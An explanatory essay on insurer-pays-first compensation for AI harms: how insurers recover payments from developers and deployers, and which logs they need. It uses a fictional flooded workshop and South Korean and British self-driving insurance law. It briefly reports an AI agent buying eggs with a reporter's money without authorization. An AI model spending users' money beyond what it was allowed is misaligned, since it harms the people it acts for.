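# Insurer-pays-first schemes for AI harms and the records they require

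## How an insurer-pays-first scheme works

In an insurer-pays-first scheme, an insurer compensates the victim of an accident before anyone has settled who was responsible, and may then recover the money from the responsible party. Property insurers have long worked this way. For example, a home insurer may pay for a kitchen fire and then try to recover the money from the maker of the dishwasher it blames. For AI harms, such a scheme would spare the victim a long dispute with the *developer*, the company that built the AI system, and the *deployer*, the business or person that put it to use. South Korea and Great Britain have written schemes of this kind for self-driving cars. No country appears to have a general one for AI harms, so anyone judging the idea outside motoring has to rely on lawsuits, existing laws and proposals.

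An insurer needs little evidence to pay the victim but much more to recover the money afterwards. Much of that evidence is in *logs* on the deployer's or developer's computers. Logs are time-stamped records that a system automatically makes of what it received, did and produced. A scheme can therefore serve victims well and still fail to move the cost to the party at fault.

*First-party insurance* pays the policyholder's own losses, as health, property and cyber policies do. *Liability insurance* pays what the policyholder owes to others. The two often overlap, since a business's liability insurer routinely pays for injuries that the victim's own health policy already covers (Geistfeld 2026, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*). But a property insurer owes its customer money as soon as a covered loss occurs, whereas a liability insurer ordinarily owes nothing until its policyholder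 is found liable or the insurer decides to settle.

### A flooded workshop

The following claim is fictional. Ruth Hale makes furniture in a rented ground-floor workshop. Northgate, the company that manages the building, lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) control the heating. A software company called Tern built the agent and sells access to it. In January the flat above the workshop is empty, and the agent has instructions to keep energy bills down. During a hard frost one night, the heating in the flat goes off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and by morning Hale has lost $40,000 of timber and machinery.

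Hale calls Lakeside Mutual, which insures the contents of the workshop. An adjuster inspects the floor and the pipe and checks the policy, and Lakeside pays three weeks later. Nobody has asked about AI yet, and Hale's payment doesn't depend on it. A real policy would probably have a deductible, the amount the policyholder bears before the insurer pays, but the sums below leave it out.

Lakeside then tries to get its money back. Northgate's staff say they never touched the heating, and several explanations fit the facts. Northgate may have given the agent no minimum temperature, or it may have set a minimum of 10°C, which the agent then overrode. Or the agent may have sent a sensible command and a broken valve failed to respond, in which case Lakeside should claim against the valve's maker. The water damage would look the same in all three cases. Lakeside could tell which happened from the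 agent's log, but Tern holds it. Lakeside can ask Tern for the log, go to court to get it, or drop the claim.

### Who pays first

Hale's claim follows the simplest design, in which the victim's own insurer pays and then takes over the victim's legal claim. This design needs no new legislation, but it protects only people who already hold the right policy. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes several harms that few victims would be insured against. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without authorization, and an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares. First-party cover is incomplete even in motoring, where nearly everyone has a policy. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that American states require drivers to carry cover for injuries to other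 people but leave cover for the driver's own injuries optional.

A legislature can fill the gap by making the insurer of the vehicle, or of the deployer, directly liable to the victim. Under such a law, Northgate's insurer would owe Hale $40,000 once she showed that the agent had caused the flood, regardless of who made the mistake. Most of the road schemes work this way. In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. In South Korea, the vehicle owner's insurer still pays first and can then seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Establishing Insurance System Including Mandatory Autonomous Vehicle Driving Information*.

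Direct liability also limits whom the insurer can pursue afterwards. Lakeside can pursue Northgate, Tern or both. Northgate's insurer generally cannot sue Northgate, because the anti-subrogation doctrine bars an insurer that takes over its customer's position from suing that customer (Cozen O'Connor, *Understanding the Anti-Subrogation Doctrine*). That insurer can pursue only Tern and perhaps the maker of the valve. It depends more on the developer's records than Lakeside does, because it has no easier party to pursue.

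The remaining design replaces the insurer with a public fund. Haykel describes no-fault compensation as a "net" that would pay victims of AI agents swiftly without assigning blame, and Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed version modelled on the programmes that compensate people injured by vaccines. A fund can compensate people who have no insurance. The law that sets it up determines whether it can then recover the money from the developer. If it can't, nobody has to prove that Tern built a bad agent, and the only records needed are those showing that an AI system caused the loss. Such a fund may help victims, but it creates little pressure for better logs.

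### What the insurer takes over

Lakeside can pursue Tern through *subrogation*, in which an insurer that has paid a loss takes over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused it. In an opinion available on FindLaw, a New York appeals court describes the insurer as standing in its customer's shoes to seek repayment from third parties "whose wrongdoing has caused a loss". Lakeside's payment to Hale is not evidence of wrongdoing by Tern, and if Hale could not have won against Tern, Lakeside cannot either.

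Statutory schemes can keep the same condition. The British Act lets the insurer claim only from someone who was already liable to the injured party, so an insurer that paid without any argument about fault may still have to argue fault with the manufacturer.

An insurer that takes over a customer's claim also takes on its weaknesses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2008) cites a Florida case in which the insurer Allstate lost because the limitation period, the time within which a claimant must sue, had run out on its customer's claim. The months Lakeside spends requesting logs therefore count against the time Hale had to sue. Holland & Knight also points to the economic loss rule, which broadly keeps purely financial losses out of product liability claims and leaves them to contract. Hale's ruined timber is physical damage to her own property, so the rule should not block Lakeside's claim.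 If the agent had only locked her out for a week and made her lose some orders, the rule might have ended the claim. Many of the losses that AI agents cause are purely financial.

A contract can also defeat a claim even when the customer alleges gross negligence. In March 2004, thieves cut into the vault of a Manhattan bank and took about $590,000 in cash and the contents of more than 20 safe deposit boxes. No alarm brought the police. The bank sued its two alarm companies, ADT and Diebold, whose contracts both capped their liability at $250. Writing for New York's highest court in *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc*, Judge Ciparick (2012) held that such a cap gives no protection against gross negligence, meaning conduct that shows reckless indifference to the rights of others, and that the bank had alleged enough to meet that standard. The claim against Diebold still failed because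 its contract also contained a *waiver of subrogation*, in which the bank promised to seek compensation only from its own insurer. The court treated this waiver as a complete defence. ADT's contract had no such clause, so the claim against it for the bank's own losses went ahead.

The allegations went beyond ordinary negligence largely because of records. The bank's expert listed 17 telephone-line failures in the three months before the burglary, and the bank said that both companies had known of malfunctions for weeks and told nobody. Ciparick contrasted this with an earlier case in which a fur dealer complained only that the alarm company should have fitted more sensors and inspected the premises. That was ordinary negligence, so the contractual limits held. A record of ignored warnings may therefore be far more useful to an insurer than a log of the accident, because it can defeat a contractual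 cap on liability. A waiver of subrogation holds even then, although a New York trial court noted that the policyholder may still sue for the part of the loss that falls within the deductible.

AI developers' standard contracts contain similar caps. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, expressly including strict product liability claims, and send disputes to a single arbitrator. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has a similar 12-month cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and also requires arbitration. Anthropic's terms forbid either side to assign its rights without consent. A developer might cite that clause against an insurer, but the argument could well fail because subrogation usually arises by operation of law, not by assignment.

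How much this matters depends on whose claim the insurer has taken over. Suppose that Tern uses terms like Anthropic's and that Northgate pays it $250 a month. The flood also damaged the building, and Northgate's property insurer has paid for the repairs. That insurer takes over Northgate's claim, so it can expect at most $3,000 from Tern. Lakeside takes over Hale's claim. Hale never signed anything with Tern, so the cap should not bind her or an insurer that takes over her claim. Because the same flood and defect can produce claims of such different value, a legislature that makes the deployer's insurer pay first should specify whose claim that insurer takes over. Britain's Act gives the insurer the injured party's claim.

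A developer that pays a recovery claim in full may be able to get the money back from its customer. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to reimburse it for third-party claims related to the customer's own applications, and the 12-month cap does not limit that obligation. If Tern had the same clause and Northgate had built its heating application on Tern's model, Tern could pay Lakeside $40,000 and then require Northgate to reimburse it. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower, covering claims over data the customer supplied and over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

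### What the insurer must prove

To recover from Tern, Lakeside has to establish four things, and each calls for a different kind of record.

| What Lakeside must show | The question in Hale's claim | Records to look for | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system was acting | Did the agent turn off the heating, or did a person or a timer? | Log of commands, with the account or program that issued each one | Northgate, Tern |
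| It caused the loss | Did the pipe freeze because of that command? | Temperature readings, valve status, plumber's report | Northgate, Lakeside |
| A fault or defect lay behind it | Should the agent have kept the flat above freezing, and could Tern have built it to do so? | Instructions and settings, model version, test results, earlier complaints | Tern, Northgate |
| This developer was responsible | Whose model, surrounding software and instructions produced the command? | Contracts, version history, a trace of which component took each step | Every company in the chain |

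Good logs help a lot with the first two rows of the table. They help much less with fault or defect, which depends on comparing what the developer did with what it could have done. Weil and colleagues describe the American tests. In negligence, the claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable, that the defendant failed to take a precaution a reasonable person would have taken, and that the precaution would have prevented the injury. In product liability, the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless, but must show that the product had a defect and that correcting it would have prevented the harm. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, so the category fits a cracked casting better than software, whose copies are normally identical. That leaves defects in design and in warnings. For a design defect, most states ask whether a feasible alternative would have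 made the product substantially safer without comparable sacrifices in price or performance.

Lakeside would need more than a log showing that the agent shut off the heating at 11:40 p.m. It would also want to know whether Tern had tested the agent in freezing weather, whether other customers had reported burst pipes, and how hard it would have been to add a rule against letting an empty flat freeze. An engineer might try to rerun the agent with the same instructions and weather data, but would need the version of the model that was running in January, which Tern may have replaced by spring.

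Product liability also applies only to products, and American law is unclear on whether software with no physical body counts as one. Weil and colleagues think product liability would not cover models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or systems offered through free access. An injured person can still claim negligence in such cases, but needs evidence about what people at the company did, which is usually harder to get.

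Of the four questions, which company was responsible is the least settled. A model's behaviour depends on both its developer and whoever deploys it, and Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American courts have set few precedents for dividing the bill between them. If Northgate's only instruction was "minimize cost", Tern will say that Northgate got what it asked for. A full record of the instructions may therefore defeat Lakeside's case against Tern. The record would still be useful, because Lakeside could turn to Northgate before the larger bills arrived.

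These records can also be deleted while the insurer is deciding what to do. Under OpenAI's agreement, the company deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the material or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. A deployer that cancels its subscription soon after an accident may start that 30-day period without meaning to.

### When recovery is worth pursuing

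An insurer with a plausible claim still has to decide whether to spend money on it. The basic rule is to pursue recovery if

*p* × *R* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *R* is the sum recoverable and *C* is the cost of trying. The figures that follow are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Lakeside has paid $40,000 and expects to spend $15,000 on investigation. With the agent's logs, it estimates a 60% chance of recovering the $40,000. The expected recovery is $24,000, so pursuing the claim has an expected gain of $9,000. Without the logs, the chance falls to 15% and the expected recovery to $6,000. Lakeside would then drop the claim, because pursuing it has an expected loss of $9,000. The break-even chance is 37.5%. Lakeside should therefore pay at most $9,000 for the logs, on top of the $15,000 for investigation.

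The recoverable sum, *R*, matters as much as the chance of recovering it, *p*. If a court blamed Northgate and Tern equally, and Tern had to pay only its half, *R* would fall to $20,000. A 60% chance of recovering that is worth $12,000, less than the $15,000 cost of the investigation. The insurer whose recovery is capped at $3,000 would lose money by spending $15,000 to investigate, unless the logs revealed something bad enough to override the cap.

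The rule as stated also assumes that Lakeside commits all its money at the start, which a sensible insurer would avoid. Suppose that $3,000 of the $15,000 goes to obtaining and reading the logs, and that the logs always show whether a case will win, which six in ten will. Lakeside then spends the other $12,000 only on winning cases, so its average cost drops to $10,200 and its expected gain rises to $13,800. Real logs are rarely so conclusive, but early access saves money even when they show a weak case, because Lakeside can drop it before spending the rest.

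Under this rule, small losses are worth pursuing when enough of them share a cause, because one investigation can then serve every claim. An insurer would not spend $15,000 to recover a single $400 loss. But suppose many of a travel insurer's customers each lost $400 when the same booking agent reserved the wrong dates. With a 50% chance of success, the expected recovery is $200 per claim, or $150 after $50 in handling costs. If the shared investigation into the agent costs $300,000, the insurer breaks even at 300,000 ÷ 150 = 2,000 claims. That number depends heavily on the chance of success. At 25%, each claim contributes only $50, and the insurer needs 6,000 of them. At 12.5%, the expected recovery only covers the handling costs, so no number of claims would pay for the investigation.

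Pooling does little to spread the insurer's risk if all 2,000 claims depend on the same alleged defect, because they will tend to succeed or fail together. The insurer has staked $400,000 on a roughly even chance of getting back either $800,000 or nothing. A cautious insurer would want well over 2,000 claims before starting. Contracts can raise that number further. Anthropic's business terms, for example, waive the right to take part in a class action. If terms of that kind forced the insurer to arbitrate each claim separately, and the handling cost per claim rose from $50 to $200, the insurer would lose its whole expected return.

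An insurer may receive large groups of matching claims. Weil and colleagues warn that when many businesses build on a few developers' models, a failure in one model may appear in many applications at once. But to the insurer, the claims would look like unrelated complaints about a hotel, a flight and a hire car, made to different companies over several months. To connect them, the insurer would need to know which model and version had handled each booking.

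## South Korea: motor insurers pay first and a public committee investigates

South Korea attached its scheme to compulsory motor insurance, which already paid most injured people without a long inquiry into who had been careless. The *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Security Act* (2009), an older English version of the governing law, holds a car's operator, usually the owner, liable for anyone the car kills or injures. If the victim was outside the car, the operator avoids liability only by proving that nobody running the car was negligent, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. The owner is therefore liable when the self-driving system fails, and the victim can claim directly from the owner's insurer. The insurer cannot use the defect as a reason to refuse payment, but the defect might later let it recover its money.

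A 2020 amendment kept this arrangement for self-driving cars and added Article 29-2, which lets the insurer recover what it paid out if a defect caused the crash. The insurer can pursue the carmaker. Kim, Ki and Youn (2024) point out in *Lv.4 자율주행자동차 보험제도 관련 법 개정 방안에 관한 연구*, a study of insurance for driverless cars, that it can also pursue the company that supplied the driving software or the data the car relied on. Cho and Kim (2021) add in *자율협력주행 상용화촉진을 위한 법제개선 과제*, a review of the country's self-driving laws, that the defect may have come from a firm that converted an ordinary car, or from poor upkeep after the sale.

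Article 29-2 gives the insurer someone to pursue but doesn't make the case easier to win. The insurer still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the crash, both of which Kim and colleagues call very hard to prove. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it followed the legal standards in force when it supplied the product, or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Kim and colleagues conclude that product liability is a poor way to compensate people hurt in car crashes.

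Twelve insurers began selling policies for self-driving business vehicles at the end of September 2020, at premiums about 3.7% above those for ordinary commercial vehicles, according to *Insurance Companies to Begin Offering Policies for Autonomous Vehicles in September* (2020) from the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the country's financial regulator. Oh's *Special Sales of Autonomous Vehicles for Business Use* reported at the time that about 100 test vehicles were eligible. Insurers had no crash statistics on which to base prices, so they used the rates from an earlier policy for test vehicles and planned to adjust them later. The 3.7% difference is therefore weak evidence of how risky the cars were or how much insurers expected to recover from manufacturers.

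The policies cover crashes caused by system defects or hacking. They also cover crashes for which a court or an investigation finds the owner not liable, where an ordinary liability insurer would owe nothing. In return, the owner must cooperate with the investigation, and has a reason to, because a crash caused by a system defect does not raise the next year's premium. This rule may need more detail as the cars spread, since Seoul Shinmun's *사고 줄이는 AI, 보험료는 왜 안 싸질까… 자율주행차 보험의 ‘역설’* (2026) reports that insurers still lack precise rules on when a crash caused by AI should lead to a surcharge.

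### The recorder and the committee

Article 39-17 requires the manufacturer to fit each self-driving car with a recorder, known internationally as a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to Cho and Kim, it must record when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the human to take over, and other information needed to find the cause of a crash. The owner must keep the data for six months. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to 20 million won.

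A Korean insurer can get the recorder data from its own customer, who has agreed to help, whereas the insurer in Ruth Hale's claim had to ask a likely opponent for the log. But the owner only has to keep the data for six months. Treatment for a serious injury can last longer than that, so an insurer that waits to see the full cost before investigating may find that the owner has lawfully deleted the data.

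The insurer also needs records that the owner doesn't have. Cheon Ji-yeon of the Korea Insurance Research Institute complains that insurers find it hard to get vehicle data directly (Hong 2026, *자율주행차 데이터 공유 법제화해 보험사 접근성 높여야*). Cheon wants a standard format and a law that requires sharing, so that insurers can set premiums for each type of driving system and work out who was responsible for a crash.

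A public committee can fill part of this gap. The 2020 draft rules gave it 20 expert members and put its secretariat inside the Korea Transportation Safety Authority's car safety institute, according to Lee's *The Era of Autonomous Driving Intensifies... Insurance Systems Also Become More Concrete*. Under Article 39-15, the committee may secure the recorder after a crash and collect, use and pass on its data. An insurer can then rely on public engineers for some of the work it would otherwise pay for, which makes smaller claims worth pursuing.

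### What the investigators found

The recorder's main weakness is that it logs only individual events. Kang, Woo and colleagues (2023), researchers at the safety authority, explain in *자율주행자동차 데이터 기록장치의 기록 조건 및 항목에 대한 방향성 연구* that a DSSAD records when the system changed state, for example from on to off. A separate device, the event data recorder (EDR), stores a continuous series of speeds and other readings from before a crash. But an EDR may save nothing if the crash was too light to set off an airbag or tighten a seat belt. The insurer would then know that the car had been driving itself, but not how fast it was going or whether it braked. Such crashes matter to insurers because, according to the researchers, about 90% of the people hurt on Korean roads have minor injuries.

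Kang and colleagues also describe five crashes that the authority's specialists examined between 2022 and September 2023. All five involved test vehicles on temporary permits. These vehicles record more data, including video, than the law requires of ordinary self-driving cars.

In the most revealing case, a car was driving itself towards a school zone, where its permit did not allow self-driving. It warned the test driver and handed over control, but the driver didn't notice. The car coasted through the zone at 30 km/h, 10 km/h over the limit, and hit a road sign in the middle of a roundabout. The log recorded that the system had switched off because the driver turned the steering wheel, but the driver had not touched the wheel until just before the impact.

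If the car had hit a pedestrian, that wrong entry could have decided the recovery claim. It would suggest that a human took control and then drove into someone, which would not help an insurer prove a defect. The corrected version raises questions that might help the insurer, such as whether the warning was clear enough and why the car kept moving when nobody was steering it. Because the log came from the system under suspicion, an insurer would want to check it against steering data or video.

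Another car was hit from behind as it repeatedly edged forward and stopped while trying to turn right. Its self-driving system had no way to recognise a collision, so it did not register this one. The investigators found the same gap in other test vehicles. A recorder that saves data only when the driving system detects a crash would have saved no data from this crash.

Good records can also show that the software was not at fault. When a vehicle cut in front of a test car leaving a bus stop, the investigators compared the acceleration the system had requested with the car's actual speed, moment by moment. They concluded that the system had detected the other vehicle and responded properly. An insurer with that analysis could drop its claim against the developer at once. In a fourth crash, a human was driving when the test car clipped another car's wing mirror, so the software was not at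 issue. Fault was less clear in the fifth, where a taxi struck the test car on a left turn, but the test car's rear wheel had crossed into the taxi's lane where the bend tightened. Liability might depend on the map and the shape of the junction as much as on the log.

Kang and colleagues recommend that cars keep continuous data and images, and record near misses as well as crashes. They doubt that investigators will often be able to reconstruct why an AI-based system chose a manoeuvre, and would concentrate on what it perceived and what it then did. Reconstruction may become harder still, because the government now wants Korean firms to adopt *end-to-end* driving, in which a single AI model turns sensor readings into driving commands. The transport ministry acknowledges in its plan for a city-wide trial, *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026), that faults in such systems are hard to diagnose. This is a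 problem for the scheme because the insurer has to prove a defect.

### Few chances to recover

Vehicles on temporary permits had 7 accidents in 2022, 27 in 2023 and 30 in 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Temporary Operation Autonomous Vehicle Accidents Quadruple*. Testing also grew, so these counts don't show that the cars became more dangerous. The ministry's plan puts the annual distance driven in trials at 1.14 million km in 2020 and 4.4 million km by the first half of 2025. The safety authority says it will set up an accident database and buy X-ray equipment to look for defects in key components, which suggests it expects more work.

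No Korean insurer appears to have publicly reported recovering money from a manufacturer under Article 29-2. This is only weak evidence that the scheme has failed, since insurers and carmakers could settle privately, and most of the crashes that Kang and colleagues describe look too small to justify a lawsuit. But South Korea is not yet proof that recovery moves the cost of crashes to developers.

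The rules for test vehicles make recovery even less likely. The ministry notes that only companies developing self-driving technology may operate vehicles on temporary permits, so the insurer's customer will often be the firm that wrote the software. After a software fault, the insurer would have to claim from its own policyholder, which American courts generally forbid. Cho and Kim assumed that a Korean insurer could make such a claim, but wanted to bar it in official pilot zones unless the insured firm had caused the crash on purpose. They argued that trials exist to find defects in unfinished technology, and that firms would stop running them if they were billed for every defect.

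Ordinary motorists have produced few test cases either. Article 29-2 took effect just as South Korea was opening the way for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in set conditions but may ask a human to take over. Few carmakers have wanted to sell them. According to the ministry's plan, Honda stopped after building 100, and BMW had a model certified in 2024 but did not sell it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached South Korea in November 2025, and about 3,000 cars there can use it. The ministry thinks the technology is good enough for Level 4 or 5, where no human needs to drive, but the law treats it as Level 2 driver assistance because the driver remains responsible. A crash involving the most capable driving software Korean motorists can buy would therefore seem to fall outside Article 29-2.

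### Driverless services

In the government's largest trial, the insurer cannot recover its costs from the company responsible for a crash. Under the January 2026 plan, about three companies will share 200 cars in Gwangju, starting with a test driver behind the wheel and moving in stages to no one on board. After a crash, a motor policy pays the victim. Investigators then work out whether the cause was a manufacturing defect, the AI software, a mistake in remote monitoring or a hack, and a second policy covers the cost. In March 2026 the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport chose Samsung Fire & Marine to provide the cover, with limits of 10 billion won per accident and 30 billion won a year.

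This is close to what Cho and Kim had asked for, and the ministry gives a similar reason. It believes fear of compensation claims and higher premiums has made companies too cautious to test in difficult conditions.

Recovery is supposed to give developers a financial reason to prevent crashes, so a scheme without it needs another source of pressure. In Gwangju, the ministry can take cars away from a company whose technology keeps causing the same kind of accident and does not improve within a set period. The ministry doesn't have to prove a defect in court or show that any one crash was expensive, but it does need records that show several crashes had the same cause. The plan calls for the committee, the companies and the insurer to work together on recorder data. After a run of minor collisions, a developer may well worry more about losing cars than about an insurer's claim. However, the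 threat depends on the government supplying the cars, so it would not work on a company that used its own.

The rules for commercial driverless services are still unsettled. Kim and colleagues would have the owner's insurer continue to pay first, because the owner still decides where the car goes and benefits from the trip. They would also create a legal role for the person who monitors the car remotely and can take control in an emergency. This supervisor would have to carry liability insurance. Article 29-2, which now mentions only defects, does not clearly cover a crash caused by a remote supervisor when the car has no defect. They would extend it to let the owner's insurer recover its payment when the supervisor's negligence caused the crash.

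The rules also leave gaps for victims. The operator is almost automatically liable for death and injury, but claims for damaged property generally depend on someone's fault, which may be hard to find when no human was driving. Hwang Hyun-ah of the Korea Insurance Research Institute has suggested extending the operator's liability to property, according to Asia Economy's *Legal and Insurance Preparations Must Begin Ahead of the Autonomous Vehicle Era*. Hwang also wants separate cover for hacking and would hold telecom companies liable when a lost connection causes a crash.

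Paying first seems to be the least disputed part. Asia Economy reported that British and Korean engineers at a London forum in April 2026 discussed a "pay first, settle later" model for driverless services and a new legal category for companies that run them. Settling afterwards is harder because many parties may be involved. At a National Assembly seminar in August, Kim Jong-gap, a director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, listed service operators, manufacturers, software suppliers, safety managers, remote assistants and repair firms, and complained that their duties are spread across several laws. Seol (2026), in *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*, reports that Kim wants a single law to cover permits, crash investigation and liability. Clearer duties would help an insurer, which could then compare each company's records with its legal duties.

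## Great Britain: insurers answer for crashes of self-driving cars

Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a British insurer is itself liable to the victim, even if nobody in the car did anything wrong. A Korean insurer, by contrast, pays because the car's owner is liable.

Section 2 applies when an insured car wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and damaged property, with the same upper limit on property damage as in ordinary compulsory motor insurance. It doesn't have to pay for the car itself, for goods the car was carrying for hire or reward, or for property in the insured person's care. The policy cannot narrow this duty, except in some cases of altered or outdated software. The victim can still sue the manufacturer or another driver.

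Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if no person is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The scheme therefore excludes software that a driver has to supervise. The Act also covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely and lawfully. The wider rules for approving such cars are unfinished. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the safety principles that will guide approvals were still a draft in September 2026. Insurers have had little chance to use the Act, so most of what follows is based on its wording rather than on decided cases.

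The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend changes to the law, reviewed the 2018 Act and concluded in January 2022 that it was "good enough for now". However, they found that the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured drivers, had no arrangements for claims under the Act when a self-driving car was uninsured. The government says it is working with the bureau to give victims of these crashes a way to claim compensation.

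### The person in the driving seat

Compulsory motor insurance normally covers only what a driver owes to other people. A driver who hits a tree and breaks a leg gets nothing for the injury unless they bought extra cover. When a car is driving itself, Section 2 makes the insurer liable to "an insured person or any other person" who suffers damage, so someone sitting behind the wheel can claim much as a passenger could.

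The size of the claim can therefore depend on whether the car was driving itself when it crashed. Suppose a motorway crash leaves the person in the driving seat with injuries worth £60,000. If the car was driving itself and caused the crash, the insurer owes £60,000. If the system had switched off two seconds earlier and the human then made a mistake, the insurer owes nothing for those injuries. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence in which the Department for Transport sought views before writing detailed rules, explains that the policyholder may also have to pay the excess (the British term for a deductible) and lose a no-claims discount.

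The person in the driving seat therefore has a strong incentive to believe that the car was driving itself, and the insurer has an equally strong incentive to doubt it. They can disagree honestly, because a driver who looks up from a film just before an impact may not know whether the system was still on.

Whether the car was driving itself matters less to a pedestrian, because the same insurer will probably pay either way. But if a human was in control, the pedestrian has to prove that the human drove carelessly, whereas section 2 requires proof only that the car caused the accident.

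Insurers have relied heavily on drivers' accounts to process claims. The Department for Transport expects these accounts to become less useful, since people in self-driving cars may not be watching the road, and a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger may have nobody on board. The car's data will be the best evidence. In many cases, the *authorised self-driving entity* will hold it. This is the company that the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes responsible for an approved vehicle's safety and legal compliance.

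If a car has several self-driving features, the 2024 Act requires the government to authorise them so that it is possible to tell which one, if any, is engaged at a given moment. This deals with only part of the problem, because an insurer also needs to get that information, perhaps years later, from a company it may want to sue. A Korean insurer can at least ask its own customer, who must keep the recorder data for six months.

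### When the car's user is partly to blame

Under section 3, an injured person's own carelessness reduces the payment, as it would in an ordinary accident claim. If a cyclist's claim is worth £40,000 and a court finds the cyclist 25% responsible, the insurer owes £30,000.

The person in charge of the car can lose all compensation only if the accident was *wholly* due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate, such as in thick fog. If the car also braked too late for the conditions, the person's negligence would not be the whole cause, and the insurer could argue only for a reduction. To make either argument, the insurer must know when and where the person switched the system on. It would also want to know which roads and weather the designers had approved the system for, known as its *operational design domain*.

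Section 4 deals with software. An insurer may exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own losses if the accident was a direct result of either of the following:

- alterations to the software that the policy prohibits, which the insured person made or knew about
- a failure to install an update that the insured person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

For an insured person who is not the policyholder, such as the policyholder's spouse, the exclusion for alterations applies only if that person knew that the policy prohibited the alterations.

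The Act doesn't let the insurer use this exclusion against an injured pedestrian or anyone else outside the policy. The insurer pays the pedestrian and may then recover the money from the insured person responsible, to the extent the policy allows. In the United States, by contrast, an insurer generally can't sue its own customer. The British right of recovery gives the insurer a reason to investigate its customer before the manufacturer.

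To prove that a customer neglected an update, the insurer would need to know when the manufacturer released it, how clearly the manufacturer explained its importance, and which version the car was running. The manufacturer will often hold that evidence and may supply it willingly, since a neglected update shifts blame away from the company. Evidence that the latest version was defective may be much harder to get. An insurer that relies only on what the manufacturer volunteers could therefore pursue too many customers and too few manufacturers.

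### Recovering the payment

Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes the injured party, anyone else who was liable to that party has the same liability to the insurer under section 5. The insurer can therefore recover from them without relying on the general law of subrogation, but it must still show negligence, a defective product or some other legal basis for its claim.

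Under the 2018 Act, proof that the self-driving system was on makes the insurer liable to the victim, provided that the car caused the accident. The insurer needs much more than this proof to recover the money from the manufacturer. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains how a recorder can confirm that the system was in control. It adds that this would establish that the manufacturer or the authorised entity was legally liable, rather than the person on board, but the Act does not assign liability for compensation that way.

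One possible basis for that claim is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The Law Commissions reported difficulties in applying the Act to new technology, expected it to play only a limited role in regulating self-driving, and urged the government to review product liability generally. The 1987 Act covers damage to private property but not business property. If a self-driving car ran into a shop, the insurer would have to pay for the shopfront under section 2, but would need another basis, such as negligence, to recover that money from the manufacturer.

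Claims against other drivers should be simpler. Suppose a van runs into the back of a self-driving car that has stopped at a red light, injuring its passengers. After paying them, the car's insurer may need only a record of the car's speed and position to recover the money from the van driver's insurer. Nobody has to examine the self-driving software. Insurers handle this kind of dispute all the time, so they may use section 5 to recover money from many motorists before they recover any from a developer. Recoveries from motorists would help insurers control their costs, but would put no pressure on developers to improve their software.

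If a manufacturer and another driver are both to blame, section 5 may still let the insurer claim the full amount from the manufacturer. British law generally allows an injured person to recover the whole loss from any one of the people who caused it, and the manufacturer has the same liability to the insurer as it had to the injured person. The manufacturer could then ask the other driver for a contribution. If courts read the section this way, the insurer would avoid a problem Lakeside faced in the flooded workshop, where splitting the blame halved the sum it could recover and made the claim not worth pursuing.

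The insurer cannot make a profit from recovery. Suppose it settles with an injured cyclist for £80,000, and a court later decides that the manufacturer's liability to the cyclist was £100,000. If the insurer recovers the full £100,000, it must give the extra £20,000 to the cyclist. The insurer and the cyclist together cannot take more than £100,000 from the manufacturer. These rules prevent double payment and protect a victim who accepted a low offer. They also mean that the insurer can keep at most £80,000, so it compares the cost of recovery with that amount when deciding whether to pursue the manufacturer.

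The insurer has two years from the settlement to bring its claim, whereas in ordinary subrogation the victim's own time limit keeps running. A British insurer can therefore deal with the victim first without losing its right to recover, but the evidence may be lost before the two years are up.

### Thirty-nine months of data

The Law Commissions made two recommendations about that evidence. Recommendation 73 would require vehicles' data systems to record, at a minimum, the date, time and location when:

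- the self-driving feature is switched on or off
- the car issues a *transition demand*, asking the human to take over
- the car detects a collision.

The data holder would keep these records for 39 months. The Commissions first proposed three years, the standard period for bringing an injury claim. Half of respondents agreed, and the rest were split over whether it was too long or too short. The Commissions then added three months because claims often arrive on or just before the final day. The extra time would let the insurer request the data and the data holder find and preserve it.

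This reasoning fits the victim's claim much better than the insurer's. The dates below come from an imaginary crash in which the cyclist sues late and the case takes two years to settle.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | A self-driving car hits a cyclist |
| 28 February 2031 | The cyclist sues, just inside the three-year limit |
| 1 June 2031 | The 39 months end, and the company may delete any data that nobody has asked it to preserve |
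| 1 March 2033 | The insurer and the cyclist settle |
| 1 March 2035 | The insurer's time to sue the manufacturer runs out |

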